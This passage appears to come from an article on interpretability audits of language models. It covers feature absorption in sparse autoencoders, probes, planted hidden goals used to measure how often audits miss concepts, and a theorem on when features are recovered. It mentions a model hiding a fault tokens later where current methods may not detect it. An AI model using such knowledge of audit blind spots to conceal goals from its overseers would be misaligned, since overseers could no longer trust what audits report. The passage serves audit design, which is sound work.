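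Absorption can hide much of a concept, as an example from Peng and colleagues shows. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent for words beginning with "a" activated on 88% to 100% of the words in each of four groups. In a dictionary of 2,048, the corresponding latent still activated on every word beginning with "ah", but on only 24% of those beginning with "ab", because other latents activated on the rest instead. Dictionaries with tens of thousands of latents did better. The problem also disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest ones. An auditor who watched only the "a" latent in the 2,048-latent dictionary would have concluded that the feature was absent from most "ab" words.

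Auditors who know which concept they are looking for can avoid some of these conditions by training a probe on labelled examples instead of using an autoencoder, as Google DeepMind's team recommends. The concept then doesn't have to be common in ordinary text or have its own latent. If the probe is nonlinear, the concept doesn't have to be represented linearly either. Nonlinear probes are often criticised because they can detect properties that the network never uses, but their flexibility makes a failed search stronger evidence that the concept is absent.

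Removing parts of the network is less informative. Lin and Liu point out that a removal may have no effect simply because the network spreads the concept over many places. Other components may also compensate for the missing part.

### What theory adds to a negative result

The pragmatic way to estimate how often a search misses concepts is to plant some and look for them. Researchers have trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it, an exercise that Google DeepMind's team cites with approval. If auditors found all 30 of 30 planted concepts, they could be 95% confident that their search misses fewer than about 10% of concepts of that kind.

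Results from planted concepts may not hold for other concepts. A concept that researchers plant through brief further training may be more linear, or more prominent, than one that a model developed over months of ordinary training. Testing more planted concepts cannot rule this out. To extend the results to other concepts, auditors need a reason to think that training leads models to represent both kinds in the same way, and a derivation of linearity would give one.

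Current theory gives a reason to expect linearity only at the last layer, where softmax makes log-odds linear in the embedding. A concept that changes the odds between two tokens must therefore move the embedding along the difference between their unembeddings, and auditors who measure along that difference can't miss the effect. But this covers only a concept's influence on the next token, so a plan to hide a fault fifty tokens later may not yet be detectable this way.

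For the middle layers, theory mostly shows how the assumptions could fail. Auditors can use known counterexamples, such as onion representations and features that become linear only after normalisation, to decide what else to look for, but these examples don't show how common such features are in language models.

The theorem behind the predictions of Peng and colleagues comes closest to a guarantee. Besides the postulate, it assumes that the dictionary has the right number of active latents and nearly the lowest possible error for its size, and that no feature always accompanies another. If pᵢ is the share of inputs on which feature i is active, a dictionary with m directions is then certain to recover the feature whenever

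pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where T(m) is the sum of the frequencies of all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. A feature is safe, in other words, if it is common compared with everything the dictionary has no room for.

The guarantee covers few features. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.5, the number of features covered grows like the cube root of the dictionary size m. For a dictionary of 131,072, that is about 50, ignoring constants. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees, so the true limit is probably much higher. A second version of the theorem allows features that always accompany a more general one, as "border collie" accompanies "dog".

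Nobody knows C or T(m) for a real model, so auditors can't use the inequality to certify that a particular concept is absent, but they can use it to design the search. Training the autoencoder on text in which the concept would be common, such as transcripts of unsupervised coding, raises pᵢ, and using a larger dictionary lowers T(m). Both steps help only if the concept is linear.
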